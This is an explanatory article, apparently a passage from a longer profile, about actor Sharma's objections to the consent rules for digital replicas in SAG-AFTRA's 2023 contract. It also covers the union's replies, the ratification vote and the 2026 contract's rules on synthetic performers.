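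Sharma's published objections focused on how actors consent to digital replicas. "Consent at the time of employment isn't consent," he told the Los Angeles Times, calling it coercion because an actor who wants the job has to agree. Someone could hold this view and still be happy for actors to license digital replicas, as long as no job depended on their answer.

Modine's position was close to Sharma's. According to mxdwn, he believed that members who consented would face digital exploitation in ways the contract did not clearly define. He wanted the union to renegotiate for better terms.

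The union's answer to Johnson works less well against Sharma. SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI* explained that federal labour law limits what a union can bargain over. Wages, hours and working conditions are mandatory subjects, but the two sides discuss other matters only if both agree to. AI falls partly into each group, and the union said the boundary was unclear. The union might therefore have been unable to insist on a total ban, but a rule about what employers can demand from the people they hire looks much more like a working condition.

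### The AI terms

The contract's main rules covered replicas that a producer made with the actor's participation. The producer had to give at least 48 hours' notice of a scan, or ask at the time of hiring if the job began sooner. Consent had to be "clear and conspicuous", which meant the wording had to stand out and the actor had to sign or initial it separately, so a bold paragraph in a long contract was not enough.

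The producer also had to give a "reasonably specific" description of how it would use the replica. Critics thought "reasonably" left room for vague descriptions. The wording was new, but the union expected an arbitrator to insist on a specific description, and Cyrille told The New Republic that the phrase would hold up in court.

A producer needed new consent to use the replica in another project or in a way the description did not cover. The producer of a series could ask for consent to several episodes at once, but had to name each episode and describe how the replica would be used in it.

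If a producer used a replica for work the actor would otherwise have done, the producer had to pay the actor for the days that work would have taken, usually with residuals. But The New Republic reports that actors who made more than $80,000 for a feature film were not entitled to extra pay for a replica.

The studio owned the replica, like the footage, but needed the actor's permission to use the replica. In many cases that permission continued after the actor's death unless the actor had limited it, according to Truthdig's *SAG-AFTRA’s New Contract Falls Short on AI*. The contract had no rules on how studios stored replicas and did not stop studios from training AI systems on actors' work. The union said it could still argue that training required consent.

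Opponents were particularly worried about an exception that let a studio use a replica without consent if the picture or sound remained "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". This would let an editor repair a spoiled line, but the wording lists "scripted" and "performed" separately, so a producer could also argue that a scene qualifies because it follows the script, even if the actor never performed it. The union described the exceptions to consent as very limited. Opponents feared that studios would decide when the exceptions applied, and that an actor might not find out until the work was finished.

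### An example of consent at hiring

Suppose a producer offers a little-known actor a small part, with three days of scenes, in one episode of a streaming drama. The producer wants the actor on set for two days and a replica for the third, when the character falls from a roof. The actor gets the job only if they agree to the replica.

Under the 2023 contract, the actor would find out about the scan before accepting the part, instead of on the day. The producer would have to describe the fall and get a separate signature for it. If the actor agreed, the producer would owe three days' pay. That is about $3,474 at the daily minimum of about $1,158 after the first pay rise, ignoring any lower rates for longer bookings. One third would be for the day the producer used the replica.

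If the actor refused, the producer could hire someone else and owe nothing. The union admitted in its FAQ that a producer could refuse to hire someone who did not consent. It added that producers had always been free to turn people down for any lawful reason, and that some had already made scans a condition of employment without being open about it.

The actor would be in a better position if the studio later wanted to use the replica for a fight in another episode. The studio would have to ask again, and the actor could refuse and still keep the $3,474, though refusing might annoy a producer who could offer more work.

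Sharma was therefore right about what could happen at hiring, and the problem could be worse for a regular cast member. A producer that already knew how it wanted to use the replica throughout a season could describe every use in advance and make agreeing to all of them a condition of the job. The actor would then have a say only over changes.

Whether this amounts to coercion depends partly on the role. A supporter of the deal told The Ankler that an actor who does not want a scan should not audition to play a flying superhero, because the film will need a digital double. Requiring a scan for that role is reasonable, and few people would call it coercion. Sharma's objection is more convincing when the actor could easily do the scene in person. The pay rule gives studios less reason to use a replica then, but they could still save on crew, locations and scheduling.

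Another argument for his position is that one actor's right to refuse offers little protection if the producer can hire someone else who will agree. Unions normally solve this problem by setting terms that individuals cannot sign away, such as a minimum rate that no member can undercut to win a part. The contract could have treated replicas similarly by letting producers make consent a condition of hiring only when the role required a replica. The two sides would have argued over what a role requires, but the contract's phrase "reasonably specific" is also open to dispute.

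Enforcement was another weakness. If a studio misused an actor's replica, the actor could file a grievance through the union, but the remedies were arbitration and money. The studio would not necessarily have to delete the replica.

### Replicas that do not look like the actor

Sharma also objected that the protections did not cover replicas that failed to give a clear impression of being the actor. Movieguide quotes him as saying the contract had "significant loopholes" and put many members under an "existential threat".

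The contract treated a character who resembled a real performer as a digital replica. An entirely artificial character who resembled no one in particular was a "synthetic performer", and the producer had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain. On the last day of the talks the union also won a rule for characters that combined features of several actors. The Associated Press said that a producer who wanted a character with Denzel Washington's eyes and Margot Robbie's hair, for example, would need consent from both.

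This rule is most useful to famous people. Melissa Medína, a voice actor who had worked in technology, told The New Republic that performers without recognisable features were most at risk. If a system blends the faces of thousands of unknown actors, probably none of them could prove that theirs was included. The contract still offered some protection by giving the union a right to notice and bargaining, but that right did not let the union veto the character and gave the individual actors nothing.

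### The leaders' replies

Fran Drescher dismissed the critics as "naysayers" and accused them of exploiting the moment for attention, which did not answer Sharma's argument. Her better reply was that the union needed some language on AI in the contract, because without it there would be nothing to build on in later talks. SAG-AFTRA's *Instagram Live Q & A on AI* likewise called the terms a "starting point" for the next negotiation.

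Drescher was probably right that it is easier to improve a clause than to win a new one. But a weak clause can also become normal, and if producers spent nearly three years making consent a condition of employment, they would expect something in return for giving up that practice.

Duncan Crabtree-Ireland said that no strike, however long, could have stopped AI. This is a better answer to Johnson's objection than to Sharma's, which was about the terms on which studios could use AI. Crabtree-Ireland also argued that the union had settled when its bargaining power was at its peak, and that striking into the holidays would have weakened it. That argument applies to both objections.

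Outsiders cannot easily check that judgement, but an account from Kate Bond, a strike captain who disliked the deal, gives it some support. She told The New Republic that a member of the negotiating committee had told her the committee did not feel members could hold out any longer. If so, Sharma's demand could have been fair but impossible to win that autumn.

The union's lawyers also pointed to how far the studios had moved. In SAG-AFTRA's *Your TV/Theatrical Contracts AI Questions*, its general counsel, Jeffrey Bennett, said that as early as January 2023 the studios had claimed they did not need consent to use replicas. Compared with that position, the contract was a large gain. Sharma could accept this and still think that performers did not give the required consent freely.

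Rejecting the contract also had drawbacks. According to SAG-AFTRA (2023), actors would have gone back to the terms of the 2020 contract, mostly without the right to take new disputes to arbitration. The committee could have resumed the strike, but the AMPTP might have withdrawn some of its concessions and had no deadline for resuming negotiations. Actors would have gone without the new consent rules, at least for a time. Those who wanted to reject the deal had to believe that the studios would eventually offer something better.

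### Ratification

Some members complained that they were voting on an 18-page summary without having seen the full contract. Sharma had read the whole contract and opposed the deal, but he defended the union on this point. He explained that the union could not finish the text alone because its staff and the AMPTP's had to agree on the final wording, which took time.

Members ratified the contract on December 5 by 78.33% to 21.67%, with turnout of 38.15%, so about 30% of eligible members voted for it and 8% voted against. Cyrille, citing the union's internal figures, said that turnout was much higher than in other recent contract votes and that the level of opposition was similar. The result does not show how many "no" voters shared Sharma's concern about consent. During the voting period, someone made a deepfake of Crabtree-Ireland, which he later discussed with America's Work Force.

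### Union posts after 2023

Sharma's National Board term is due to end in 2027. SAG-AFTRA's published list of board members for 2023–2025 includes him, Johnson and Modine. It does not mark Sharma as a member or alternate of the smaller Executive Committee.

National Board members are also convention delegates, under the rules SAG-AFTRA (2023) set out after the local election. Sharma could therefore have taken part in the October 2025 convention, where delegates chose the union's executive vice president and other national vice presidents. It is unclear whether he attended.

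His two-year seat on the Los Angeles Local Board came up for election in 2025, but it is unclear whether he ran for it again or sought any other post. The union filled 39 National Board seats that year, according to Bleeding Cool, but his was not due for election. He should still be on the National Board in December 2026 unless he left early.

The January 2024 workshop suggests that he was still teaching for the union then, but it is unclear which committees he has served on since. His known public statements on AI all date from 2023.

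### The 2026 contract

The 2023 contract expired on June 30, 2026. Talks on its replacement began on February 9, paused in mid-March and ended with a tentative agreement on May 2, according to the AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). There was no strike. Sean Astin, by then the union's president, chaired the negotiating committee, and members ratified the deal on June 4, as SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) reports.

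| | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| National Board vote in favour | 86% | 89% |
| Members' vote in favour | 78.33% | 91.42% |
| Turnout | 38.15% | 19.3% |
| Expiry | June 30, 2026 | June 30, 2030 |

Opposition fell sharply, but so did participation. About 18% of eligible members voted for the 2026 contract, compared with 30% for the 2023 contract.

Under the main new AI rule, a producer who wants to use a synthetic performer has to show that it brings "significant additional value" over a live actor or a digital replica of one, the Associated Press (2026) reports. The contract does not define the phrase. According to RedShark News' *No more strikes?* (2026), critics inside the union thought it too vague and objected to a four-year term when AI was changing so quickly. The union can bargain if the use of synthetic performers grows, and has an arbitration clause, but it cannot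 strike over AI until 2030.

The contract does not appear to have changed the rule on consent at hiring. In TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, Crabtree-Ireland said that a replica differs from a synthetic performer because a real actor must consent to the replica and be paid for it. Neither the union's magazine nor the press reports mention a ban on refusing to hire actors who withhold that consent. The contract's full text may contain smaller changes.

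The new rule could make Sharma's objection more important. If producers find it hard to justify synthetic performers, some may turn to replicas of real actors and request scans with more job offers. Drescher predicted that the union could build on the 2023 language, and it has done so for synthetic performers, but apparently not for the problem Sharma raised.

It is unclear whether Sharma helped negotiate the 2026 contract. Bleeding Cool names the committee's three vice chairs, David Jolliffe, Linda Powell and Eric Goins, but not its ordinary members. If he still held his National Board seat, he could have voted when the board considered the deal in May. *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* reports that a handful of board members objected to a plan to merge two pension funds, but does not report how individuals voted. Sharma is not known to have commented publicly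 on the contract.
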